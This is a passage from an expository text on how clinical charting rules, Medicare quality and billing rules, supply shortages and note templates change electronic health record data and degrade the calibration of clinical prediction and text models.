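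Many scores carry the last value forward until a new one arrives. If a patient starts to deteriorate at 12.30 a.m., the four-hourly schedule gives the score new values at 4 a.m. Without night checks, the score uses the 8 p.m. values until 8 a.m. Some software discards old values instead, which can be worse if it then treats missing values as normal. Wan and colleagues gave missing parts of MEWS zero points, to mimic how nurses add up the score by hand. Under that rule, a patient with no recent readings scores zero, the same as a patient whose vital signs are all normal.

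Monitors keep vital signs up to date, but their readings are more likely to be distorted by movement or a poor signal than those charted by a nurse, who would recheck a suspect reading first. A score calculated from only some vital signs can also miss changes in the others, as when a patch that measures only heart and breathing rates can't detect a fall in blood pressure.

Frequent monitor readings cause the most false alerts in rules that use a patient's highest score. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alert and readings are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* readings is 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 94% for a day of readings five minutes apart. Readings that close together resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but even one score an hour gives 21%. Software can reduce false alerts by averaging readings or waiting for an abnormal value to persist. Skipping night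 checks mostly removes alerts that didn't matter. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes a study of 354 stable children after surgery in which 62% had at least one abnormal reading overnight but only 1.4% went to intensive care.

### Charting rules and fields that move

Counts can also change even if nurses check patients just as often. Suppose nurses examine ten body systems twice a day. If they chart by exception, recording only abnormal findings, a patient with one abnormal finding has 2 entries a day and a well patient has none. If the hospital starts to require an entry of "within defined limits" for each normal finding, both have 20. A model that treats more entries as a sign of concern would then overestimate concern about every patient, and the count would no longer distinguish these two.

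Rossetti and colleagues (2026) advise developers to ask which of the two methods a health system uses and whether "within defined limits" means the same thing throughout it. The exported data may not show this, or whether a reading came from a nurse or a monitor. Hospitals with the same software can have different settings, and these may change every month when the vendor updates the software.

The field where nurses record a measurement can also change. Hospital analysts find it easier to add a field to a form than to remove one, so old fields stay in use alongside new ones and the same measurement ends up in several fields. A query that reads only the old field would return fewer and fewer measurements, even if nurses measured as often as before. Rossetti and colleagues (2026) also warn against using a ward's name to identify a type of patient. If a pipe bursts on the cancer ward, its patients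 may spend two months on another floor, where the rules for routine checks may be different.

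## Quality rules that change which tests are ordered

A single Medicare rule can change testing in thousands of hospitals. In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began requiring US hospitals to report how often they completed a set of tests and treatments for severe sepsis. Because this measure, SEP-1, includes a lactate test, a lactate order may mean only that the patient met the measure's criteria.

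### What SEP-1 requires

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle*, list the steps the bundle requires. Within three hours of "time zero", staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or a lactate of at least 4 millimoles per litre must also receive a large volume of intravenous fluid. If the first lactate is above 2, staff must repeat the test. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* points out that the measure is all-or-nothing, so a case fails if staff forget a lactate test, even if they gave the antibiotics on time.

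Time zero is the first moment when the record contains three things within six hours of each other: a suspected or confirmed infection, signs of inflammation such as a fast pulse, and a sign of organ failure. Reviewers often disagree about when time zero was. A lactate above 2 counts as a sign of organ failure, so ordering the test can bring a patient under the rule.

Under SEP-1, a first lactate result of 2.1 can automatically lead to a second test, so any model that uses a quick repeat test as a sign that the clinician was worried can be wrong.

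Hospitals use prompts and protocols so that this care doesn't depend on a doctor remembering it. UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, introduced sepsis alerts, electronic order sets and documentation reminders, and describes these as common responses across the country. Some emergency departments also let nurses start the tests under a standing order. Suppose a man of 70 arrives with a cough, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 105. An alert prompts the triage nurse to send blood for lactate and cultures. Forty minutes later, a doctor examines him and thinks he has flu. Unless the exported data show which protocol the lactate order came from, it looks the same as an order from a doctor who feared the man was dying.

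### From reporting to payment

For the first ten years of SEP-1, hospitals could lose Medicare money for failing to report their compliance, but not for reporting poor compliance. Hospitals that fail to submit their quality data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

That changed in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. CMS had announced in its *FY 2024 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2023) that SEP-1 would join a programme that withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their performance. The pool for fiscal 2027 is about $1.9 billion, shared among 2,448 hospitals, according to Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). SEP-1 is one of 14 measures used to calculate how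 much each hospital gets back, and it is on the list through 2032. Compliance during 2026 counts toward payment in fiscal 2028.

The main studies of SEP-1 and lactate testing use data that end in 2017, so they describe hospitals that had much less money at stake.

### Lactate testing before and after

Rhee and colleagues studied 117,510 adults at 114 US hospitals between October 2013 and December 2017. Each patient had a blood culture order, at least two signs of inflammation and at least one sign of organ failure within 24 hours of arrival. They deliberately left lactate out of their list of signs. Lactate testing was growing, so including it would have added patients to the later years who would not have been tested earlier, and the death rate might have appeared to fall.

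| | Before SEP-1 | After SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 24 hours | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| Median of patients' highest lactate (millimoles per litre) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Died in hospital | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Discharged to a hospice | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Either | 20.3% | 20.4% |

SEP-1 probably caused only part of the 16-point rise in testing, which had begun before the rule took effect. The rate was 55.1% two years earlier, at the end of 2013. After adjustment for that trend and for how ill the patients were, the odds of a test rose 1.34-fold when SEP-1 began. That would raise a hospital's testing rate from, say, 66% to 72%. This estimate assumes that the rule did not also change the trend. When Rhee and colleagues dropped that assumption, the immediate jump was no longer statistically significant.

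Judging by the medians, about half of the tested patients had only normal lactate results (2 or below), both before and after the rule. If the extra tests had gone mainly to less ill patients, the share of normal results should have risen. The most likely reason it didn't is that everyone in the study already had a suspected infection and a failing organ, so there were few healthy people to add. The study would mostly exclude the extra tests that a triage protocol generates in people with a fever and a cough.

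The increase was larger at UPMC. *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After the Introduction of the Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure* (2021), by Barbash and colleagues, covers 54,225 sepsis admissions at 11 of its hospitals. Two years after SEP-1 began, the share of patients with a lactate test within three hours was 23.7 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The share given antibiotics within three hours rose by only 4.7 points, and the share given the required dose of fluid by 3.4. The three-hour limit may explain some of the difference from the national figures, since moving a lactate test from the fifth hour to the second raises the share without testing more patients.

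Mortality did not change at UPMC either. Jeremy Kahn, the study's senior author, said in the health system's press release that running a test just to report it doesn't help unless staff also do something else for the patient.

The evidence for SEP-1 includes studies in which patients whose care complied with the measure died less often. One is *Effects of Compliance with the Early Management Bundle* (2021), a national study by Townsend, Phillips and colleagues that used data 3,241 hospitals had reported to Medicare. But the patients in these studies differed in more than whether their care complied. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined the records of 590 people with sepsis in detail. Those whose care fell short were older, had more other illnesses and were more often in shock. They were also more likely to be confused or to have no fever, which makes sepsis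 harder to recognise. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, compliance was no longer linked to survival.

That finding also affects how to interpret a missing test. Before the rule, clinicians were usually not worried about a patient who had no prompt lactate test. Where alerts and standing orders now prompt testing in the obvious cases, the untested patients may include more whose sepsis is hard to recognise. A model that still predicts lower risk when the test is missing would underestimate the risk for these patients.

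### How far a model could go wrong

In the invented example of a compulsory lactate test, orders quadrupled and the model predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. The figures from Rhee and colleagues allow a more realistic estimate. Suppose a model uses only whether a patient has a lactate order, and learned before SEP-1 that 25% of tested patients die or go to a hospice. Because the overall rate was 20.3%, the rate among untested patients would have to be about 12.7%. After SEP-1, the model would predict 223 such outcomes per 1,000 patients, 9% more than the 204 that occurred.

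At most, the model would later have predicted 255 outcomes per 1,000, a quarter too many. That assumes every death and hospice discharge before the rule was among tested patients, which would have put their risk at 32.8%. A model with dozens of other inputs would probably depend less on whether the test was ordered and make a smaller error. The rule should therefore have damaged calibration only moderately among patients who already meet the criteria for severe sepsis.

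The error could be much greater across a whole emergency department, where clinicians used to order lactate for only a small minority of patients. Estimating it would require the testing rate among all patients before and after the rule, which these studies did not measure.

They also didn't run a prediction model. They found that ordering changed while deaths stayed level, and the effect on predictions is inferred from that. The Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model can't show how introducing SEP-1 affected predictions, because all its data came from 2018 to 2020, when the rule was already in force. The Michigan researchers took lactate and culture orders as signs of a clinician's suspicion, but staff probably placed some of those orders to comply with the rule.

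Rhee and colleagues' data show one change that would affect a model directly. Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospices rose by about as much, so the combined rate hardly changed. A model that predicted deaths in hospital perfectly in the earlier period would have overestimated them by 6% in the later one.

### Yearly tests and screening questions

Outpatient measures usually set a yearly deadline. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, whose measures US insurers use to compare health plans, counts members with diabetes who had both a blood test of kidney function and a urine test for albumin during the year. Albumin is a protein that leaks into the urine when diabetes damages the kidneys, often long before symptoms appear.

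Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 300 have albumin in their urine, a sign of kidney damage. If doctors test 400 patients without regard to risk, they find about 120 cases. If an insurer's bonus raises testing to 800 patients, they find about 240. The recorded rate of kidney damage doubles from 12% to 24%, although the same 300 people have it. A model trained on the earlier records learned to predict which patients would have both the damage and the test, so it now appears to miss half the cases. If doctors had been choosing the patients at highest risk, the first 400 tests would have found more than 120 cases and the increase would be smaller.

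Quality rules also change the interval between tests. A doctor might test a patient every three months if worried about their kidneys, but wait two years to test a stable patient. Under a measure that requires yearly testing, the stable patient is tested every year too, often in the last few months before the deadline, when insurers remind members who haven't been tested. A model that has learned to associate shorter gaps with illness would predict a higher risk for that patient.

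Screening questions raise a similar problem when the rule behind them is dropped. Medicare used to measure how many inpatients hospitals screened for social needs, such as trouble paying for food or housing. *CMS Releases 2026 IPPS Final Rule* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) reports that CMS dropped this measure in August 2025. When a hospital asks everyone, a patient with no recorded housing problem has probably said they don't have one. If the hospital stops asking routinely, the missing record may mean only that the subject never came up.

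### The blood culture shortage of 2024

Test ordering can also fall abruptly when supplies run short. In June 2024, the manufacturer of a widely used blood culture system announced a bottle shortage and projected that supply would drop by half (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues, 2025, *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions*). Hospitals had to decide within weeks which cultures to stop ordering.

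Hospitals restricted blood cultures in different ways during the bottle shortage, and each restriction affects different model inputs. Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues (2026) report in *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage at a Large Academic Medical Center* that the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre limited each patient to one set of bottles every 24 hours until late December. Guidelines recommend two or three sets. Patients with a suspected infection could still have a culture, so an input that records only whether there was one would change little, whereas a count of sets would fall sharply. At the University of Nebraska, doctors who reordered a culture within 48 hours saw a software prompt questioning the order, as Kusnik, Teran Plasencia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of a Blood Culture Bottle Shortage*. That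 would mainly affect repeat tests and the gaps between them.

The University of Utah used education and on-screen alerts to steer doctors toward ordering cultures for the patients who most needed them. Average weekly orders fell 52%, from 479.9 to 229.3 (Brown, Spivak and colleagues, 2026, *From Challenge to Opportunity*).

A fall of that size would make a model underestimate risk. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 patients on a ward have sepsis, and doctors order cultures for 8 of them and for 9 of the others. A model trained on diagnoses from careful chart reviews assigns a sepsis risk of 47% to patients with an order (8 of 17) and 2.4% to the rest (2 of 83). During the shortage, doctors order only 8 cultures, for 6 patients with sepsis and 2 without. The true risk is then 75% with an order (6 of 8) and 4.3% without one (4 of 92), so the model underestimates risk in both groups and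 predicts about 6 cases instead of 10.

The hospital might not notice. If it checks the model against the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture, it will count only the 6 patients who had one and conclude that the model is well calibrated.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the hospitals' reports cover culture use and patient care, so the effect on real models is again an inference. A sepsis model trained now on US records from 2024 may also be learning from a mix of months when cultures were easy to order and months when the shortage forced doctors to ration them.

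### The case for testing by rule

The clinical argument for SEP-1 is that sepsis kills quickly and hospitals vary in how fast they act. Sepsis Alliance, a US charity, defends it as the only nationally standardised measure of whether patients receive timely sepsis care. Mortality fell markedly under New York State's sepsis rules, which also required each hospital to adopt a protocol. Rhee and colleagues caution that reported cases also rose, so some of the improvement may reflect milder cases.

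Wider testing also helps model developers. When doctors choose whom to test, a model can learn what lactate results mean only from patients someone was worried about. Wider testing adds data from other patients. In Rhee and colleagues' study, the share of patients with no lactate result fell from 38% to 22%, leaving developers fewer missing values to estimate. Lactate is also a good test to have for everyone, because in the Boston study its result predicted survival better than its timing did.

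Testing everyone removes the information in the doctor's choice of whom to test, which slightly improved the ranking of patients in Groenwold's simulation. That loss seems reasonable in exchange for a model that no longer depends on who gets tested, provided the hospital really does test everyone.

SEP-1 doesn't go that far, because it applies only after someone has documented a possible infection. Who enters the data therefore still depends largely on clinicians' suspicion, and more than a fifth of the patients in the national study had no lactate test even after the rule. A hospital that measured lactate in every adult admitted through the emergency department would produce much better training data, but many of the blood tests would be unnecessary. A model trained on that data would also depend on the testing continuing. If doctors went back to choosing whom to test, the software would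 have to estimate lactate for every untested patient, and the model would have learned nothing about what a missing test means.

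## Templates, ready-made phrases and copied text in notes

One edit to a note template can change the wording of thousands of notes overnight, much as one Medicare rule changed which patients have a lactate test. This matters for any model that uses notes as input, because clinicians often type only a small part of the notes they sign.

### How a doctor assembles a note

A note template is a prefilled layout with headings, default sentences and fields that fetch data from elsewhere in the record. A smart phrase is a short code that expands into stored text when the doctor types it. Copy-forward means reusing text from an earlier note in a new one. On Mrs Dunn's second morning in hospital, her doctor uses all of these in a 44-word note:

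| Text | Source |
|---|---|
| Mrs Dunn, 71, Ward 6. | Imported by the template |
| Restless overnight, now settled. | Copied from yesterday's note |
| Denies chest pain, palpitations and leg swelling. | Template default |
| Temperature 37.4, pulse 88, oxygen saturation 95%, lactate 1.3. | Imported by the template |
| Heart sounds normal. Abdomen soft, not tender. | Smart phrase |
| Crackles at the right lung base. | Copied from yesterday's note |
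| Pneumonia improving. Change to antibiotic tablets. | Typed |

The doctor typed six of the 44 words. Mrs Dunn slept well, but the copied sentence describes the previous night, when she was restless. The lactate result is also a day old, because the template inserts the latest value, however old it is. A model that treats every note as new evidence would count a second restless night and a second lactate result.

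### Longer notes and more repetition

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from office visits at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The median share of a note's text that matched the same author's previous note on that patient, word for word and in the same order, rose from 47.9% to 58.8% over the same period. In 2018, clinicians typed 29% of the text in an average note, while templates supplied 56% and copying 15%. Critics call this growth "note bloat" and blame it partly on payment rules.

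*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) applied a broader definition of duplication to 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record, whoever wrote them. By that measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from another author's note.

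The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020, but part of that rise may be an artefact, because the dataset began in January 2015 and the earliest notes had few previous notes to match. Steinkamp and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish copied text from text inserted by a shared template that adds the same ten words each time.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest yearly figures, from an intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. In notes by senior doctors on the same unit, the copied share stayed at 5%. The training text for a model built on this unit's notes would therefore differ greatly depending on who wrote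 it.

One reviewer also checked the copied text in 173 of the residents' notes against orders, results and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Omissions were no more common in notes with more copying. Only outdated statements, like Mrs Dunn's restless night, became more frequent as the copied share rose.

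### Word counts and repeated text

The simplest text model is a bag of words, which ignores word order and counts how often each word appears:

log-odds of death = *a* + *w*₁ × count of word 1 + *w*₂ × count of word 2 + …

Copying inflates these counts. Suppose "restless" has a weight of 0.3 and a patient's predicted risk would otherwise be 10%. If a doctor writes the word once, the predicted risk rises to 13%. If colleagues copy the sentence into the next three notes, the count is 4 and the predicted risk rises to 27%, although the patient had only one bad night.

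Repeated text can also mislead more complex models. In *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks on four prediction tasks, using notes from a public database of hospital records. They removed repeated text by two methods, which usually did little harm to the predictions and sometimes improved them significantly. Adding duplicate notes to the input of models they had already trained could turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

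That experiment resembles what happens when staff start copying more after a model is in use, because the patient information stays the same and only the repetition grows. But the researchers added the duplicates as a deliberate attack, so the result shows that repetition can cause errors, not how often ordinary copying does. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), written by two of the same researchers and a third, later described the work as showing that bloat causes a data shift that degrades performance. The attack supports that summary better than the mild effects of removing repeated text do.

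Copied and template text may affect large language models less. Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted copied notes or template boilerplate into the records of 300 hospital admissions until the added text made up as much as half of each record. The main model they tested wrote summaries of similar quality with and without this text, but its summaries were modestly worse when the inserted text was summaries written by another AI. Summarizing a record differs from estimating a risk, so repeated text might still affect a language model that predicts deaths.

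### "Denies chest pain"

Doctors record many symptoms only to say that the patient doesn't have them. A bag-of-words model counts "chest" and "pain" in "denies chest pain" just as it does in "severe chest pain". Rule-based extractors, which search notes for set phrases, include rules to detect negation, but small differences in wording can make these rules fail. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* describes a tool that missed the negation of a series of symptoms because someone had misspelt "denies".

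A template's layout can have the same effect on a much larger scale. At a Boston health system, notes often had entries such as "suicidal behavior: none". According to *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, a standard negation tool developed on intensive care discharge summaries did not recognise such entries as negations. Chart review confirmed suicidal behaviour in only 30% of the women the system flagged, and missed negations were a major cause of the false alarms.

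Even a tool that handles negation perfectly can't detect whether anyone asked the patient about a symptom. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency department patients are having a heart attack. Doctors type "denies chest pain" only after asking, and the phrase appears in the notes of 20 of these 100 patients and 630 of the other 900. The risk of a heart attack is then 3% for patients with the phrase (20 of 650) and 23% for those without it (80 of 350).

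The department then adopts a template that puts the phrase in every note. Doctors describe any chest pain elsewhere in the note and leave the default phrase in place. The risk among patients with the phrase is now 10%, the same as in the whole department, so the phrase carries no information. A model that relied on it before the change would give everyone a 3% risk and predict 31 heart attacks instead of 100. If doctors deleted the phrase whenever a patient reported chest pain, its absence would still be informative.

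*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of how often notes record answers to questions nobody asked. Observers followed nine emergency residents through 180 consultations at two US teaching hospitals and recorded the conversations. For symptoms, the median note covered 14 body systems, but the recordings supported only 5. More than half of the notes used a blanket statement that all other systems were negative. Even among the systems that the notes listed individually, the recordings confirmed only 54%.

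Documented physical examinations were more reliable when they related to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose or throat. A normal finding is therefore better evidence when it concerns the reason for the visit. A model that gives "abdomen soft" the same weight in every note does not account for this difference.

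### Headings that reveal a suspicion

The choice of template can be more informative than the words a doctor adds to it. Suppose the same emergency department has a special template for suspected heart trouble, with the heading "Cardiac risk factors". Doctors choose it for 80 of the 100 patients having a heart attack and for 90 of the other 900 patients. A model that uses only the heading estimates a 47% risk for patients whose notes contain it (80 of 170) and a 2.4% risk for the rest (20 of 830).

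The heading, like an order for a blood culture, mainly reflects what the doctor already suspects. If the hospital merges its templates into one that includes this heading for every patient, the model will predict 471 heart attacks per 1,000 patients instead of 100. Other headings show which clinic a note came from. "Graft function", for example, might appear only in transplant clinic notes, so a model could use it to identify transplant patients even if the field below it is empty.

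Some templates insert text in response to a diagnosis. *Reducing Preventive-to-E/M Code Conversion Using a Diagnosis-Triggered Documentation Template* describes a US family medicine clinic whose software adds a passage on preventive care when the diagnoses for a visit include "annual physical examination". A hospital could add advice on foot care in the same way whenever a doctor selects diabetes. A model meant to detect diabetes from notes would then be given text that was inserted because of the diagnosis. This form of label leakage is hard to spot because the passage looks like ordinary prose.

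Note length also varies with who writes the note and whether the patient is new. After adjusting for other factors, Rule and colleagues found that notes by residents and fellows were 26% longer than those by other clinicians, and notes for new patients were 32% longer than those for returning patients. A model that uses note length as a sign of complexity may partly be detecting that a trainee wrote the note or that it was a first visit.

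### Text beyond the cut-off

Many models turn a note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and can process only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* points out that one well-known hospital model cut notes off at 512 tokens, whereas the median note in the seizure study had 1,019. Doctors commonly put their assessment and plan last, so such a model might never receive the plan.

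If a template revision adds a 300-token medication list at the top of every note, the model loses the last 300 tokens that used to fit, even if the doctor's own text is unchanged. *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length* found that predictive power varies with the type of note and the section, so the loss matters more in some notes than in others.

Models that keep only the most recent text lose more of the patient's earlier history as notes get longer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a model can take in 16 notes of 2,000 tokens each, but only 10 if notes grow by 60%, as they did in Oregon. Records are now long enough for this to matter. At one large health system, the median emergency patient in 2022 had 359 earlier notes containing about 58,700 words, according to *Call me Dr Ishmael*.

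### Stripping out the repeated text

*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a program that removes templated and repeated text from clinical notes before a model processes them. Epic's database records which templates and earlier notes went into each note, but not which characters came from which source. TRACE therefore compares the note with each of its sources, finds the longest stretch of matching text, and repeats the search in the text on either side. It deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of repeated text.

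For notes without this source information, TRACE relies on frequency. It treats a sentence or paragraph as template text if it appears in the records of more than five patients, and as copied text if it appears more than once in the same patient's record. Both methods ignore passages shorter than 50 characters. TRACE would therefore keep the default phrase "Denies chest pain" on its own line but could remove it as part of a longer list of symptoms.

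In the complete records of 1,000 Stanford patients, with notes up to 2025, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text. Two doctors who reviewed samples of the removed template text judged that clinicians had written at most 6.6% of it themselves. The researchers then trained prediction models on embeddings of the original notes and of the shortened ones:

| Outcome | Text removed | AUROC, original notes | AUROC, shortened notes |
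|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth, Stanford | 31% | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 30% | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Boston | 12% | 0.712 | 0.708 |

A large language model also extracted facts such as other illnesses about equally well from the original and shortened notes. Most of the deleted text evidently added little that a model couldn't get from the rest. For the hospital, the main attraction of shortening notes is lower cost, since providers of language models charge by the token.

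Cahoon and colleagues trained new models on the shortened notes, so their results don't show that a hospital could start using TRACE with a prediction model already in service. Even with this retraining, the balance of errors changed. The new readmission models identified more of the patients who returned to hospital but raised more false alarms, while the new bleeding model identified fewer of the patients who bled but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers suggest that removing template text could make models less sensitive to changes in documentation, but they leave testing that to future work.

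### One template revision, three kinds of model

Suppose a hospital revises its emergency note template on 1 March. It renames the heading "Assessment" to "Acute problems", drops the default phrase "denies chest pain", and moves a checklist that includes "Home oxygen: yes/no" to a form outside the note. The hospital uses a rule-based extractor, a bag-of-words model that predicts death, and a large language model that answers questions about notes.

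The extractor counts pneumonia as a current illness only if the word appears under "Assessment". It doesn't recognise the new heading "Acute problems", so it treats the text below it as part of the previous section. If that section is "Past medical history", the extractor records every new case of pneumonia listed under "Acute problems" as a past illness. Once someone noticed the error, adding the new heading to the extractor's list would fix it in minutes.

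In the bag-of-words model, the new heading adds one to the count of "acute" in every note. If that word has a weight of 0.7, every patient's predicted odds of death double, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 18%. The patients' ranking by risk doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. If the model uses only whether "acute" appears, and not how often, the word no longer helps distinguish patients because it is now in every note. The language model would probably handle either heading correctly, though it might treat a long-standing condition listed under "Acute problems" as new.

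Dropping the default phrase reduces the counts of "chest" and "pain" by one each in every note. With weights of 0.35 each, every patient's predicted odds halve, and a 10% risk becomes about 5%, even for patients with severe chest pain. The extractor used to report "no chest pain" for nearly everyone and now reports nothing, so the effect depends on whether other software treats a blank as a "no". The language model's answer may change from "no" to "not recorded", which is more accurate but is a problem if a risk score accepts only yes or no.

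Moving the checklist affects all three, because none of them can use text that is no longer in the note. The extractor finds almost no patients on home oxygen, and the bag-of-words model loses several words it relied on. The language model might infer home oxygen use from another part of the note, or wrongly classify a patient as not using it because the note doesn't mention it. Giving the models the data from the new form would solve the problem, but someone would have to connect the form to the models.

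Copy-forward would make the change harder to see. Doctors who copy from February's notes carry the old checklist into March, so returning patients' notes still include a possibly outdated answer about home oxygen, while new patients' notes have none. The models then receive different information about the two groups for reasons unrelated to their health.

### Documented cases

No published study appears to have followed a prediction model in use through a template revision. The closest evidence comes from studies that moved text tools between hospitals, but such a move changes the patients, doctors and software as well as the templates.

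*Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system* (Chapman, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-based tool that finds diagnoses of pneumonia in notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department doesn't enforce standard templates, so 288 of the tool's 782 rules only recognise section headings. The researchers then tested the tool at the University of Utah, on 100 notes of each of three types. The F-measure fell from 90.1% to 76.8% for discharge summaries and rose slightly for emergency notes and X-ray reports.

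Unrecognised or misclassified headings were the most common error at both institutions. After the researchers added 34 rules, mostly for Utah's headings, the F-measure for discharge summaries recovered to 83.4%, and 16 of the tool's 47 errors at Utah were eliminated. Many of the remaining errors in discharge summaries occurred because Utah's doctors wrote longer accounts of the hospital stay, and the tool confused diagnoses the doctors had considered early on with the final one. Renaming a heading within one hospital would be a smaller change, but it could cause the same kind of error.

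Neural networks can have similar trouble. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* describes a system that extracts information about seizures from notes. At another institution, its developers had to adapt the step that finds the relevant passage. Given the right passage, the system was only modestly worse there at classifying whether patients were seizure-free.

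Evidence from live use is harder to interpret. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) reports a three-month silent trial in 2025 of a system that searches notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system did worse on 884 new notes than in earlier tests on past records. The researchers attribute this to changes in both documentation and the mix of patients, but their results don't separate the two.

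Hospitals make template changes large enough to study. NYU Langone, a New York health system, introduced its first standard note templates on general medical wards at three hospitals, according to *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*. *From Pen to Portal* found that urology clinic letters at a London hospital became shorter but more reliant on templates after the hospital moved to Epic's software. Both projects set out to assess the documents rather than the accuracy of models that use them.

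## The 2021 and 2023 changes to US visit billing rules

Payment rules also shape what doctors write. In the US, the fee for a visit depends on its evaluation-and-management (E/M) code, which grades the visit by complexity, usually from level 1 to level 5. Until 2021, that level depended partly on how many questions and examination findings the doctor recorded.

### Counting questions and findings

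Medicare issued documentation guidelines in 1995 and 1997, and doctors could follow either version for a given visit. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) explains both. The level depended on three components: the history, the physical examination and the medical decision-making. To reach a given type of history, a doctor had to meet every requirement in its row:

| Type of history | Facts about the present illness | Body systems asked about | Past, family and social history |
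|---|---|---|---|
| Problem focused | 1 to 3 | None | None |
| Expanded problem focused | 1 to 3 | 1 | None |
| Detailed | 4 or more | 2 to 9 | 1 area |
| Comprehensive | 4 or more | 10 or more | 2 or 3 areas |

Suppose Mrs Dunn sees her family doctor three weeks after leaving hospital. The doctor records how long she has been coughing, how bad the cough is, when it occurs and what helps. He also covers her past illnesses and her smoking, and asks about nine body systems, which makes the history "detailed". If he adds "skin: no complaints", the history covers ten systems and becomes "comprehensive", which can support a higher fee if the other components are also high enough.

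The 1997 rules counted examination findings in the same way. One to five findings from a published list qualified as the lowest type of examination, at least six as the next, and at least twelve as the third. The highest type normally required at least two findings in each of nine body systems.

CMS told doctors not to choose a level by the volume of their documentation, but recording more of the items that counted toward a level took more words. It also warned them that "if it is not documented, it has not been done", so a doctor who examined a patient's skin and didn't write it down got no credit. A template could quickly supply the missing items. The rules also allowed a doctor to list the relevant answers and then note that all other systems were negative, the blanket statement common in emergency residents' notes. The American Medical Association, which maintains the visit codes, blames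 this checkbox approach for note bloat in its *CPT® E/M Overview*.

### Decisions or minutes

On 1 January 2021, the history and examination stopped counting toward the billing level of an office visit. Doctors still have to do whatever history and examination are medically appropriate, but they now choose the level by either their decision-making or their total time on the day of the visit, including work before and after the consultation. For a returning patient, 30 to 39 minutes makes a level 4 visit and 40 to 54 minutes a level 5, according to an AMA toolkit.

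The AMA's *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Code and Guideline Changes* (2022) defines decision-making by three elements: the problems the doctor addresses, the data they review, and the risk of the treatment or tests they choose. To qualify for a given grade, a visit has to reach it on two of the three. If Mrs Dunn has stable heart failure and stable high blood pressure, and her doctor renews her tablets, the visit is "moderate" on problems and on risk, which makes it level 4 no matter how little he writes about her skin.

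The new rules still count some things, such as tests. Ordering or reviewing three different tests is enough for a moderate grade on data. Doctors can also get credit for a test they discussed with the patient and decided against, if they document this.

In January 2023, the same approach took effect for hospital, emergency, nursing home and home visits, except that emergency doctors can't use time to choose the level. The 2023 revision also removed the separate codes for observation care, in which a patient stays in hospital while doctors decide whether to admit them. Doctors now bill these stays with the codes they use for admitted patients. CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026) shows that these rules still apply.

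### Notes that did not shrink

*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) presents the first large study of the 2021 change. From September 2020 to April 2021, Apathy and three colleagues followed 303,547 clinicians at 389 organisations that use Epic's software, and they published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Note length and the time clinicians spent in the record did not change meaningfully.

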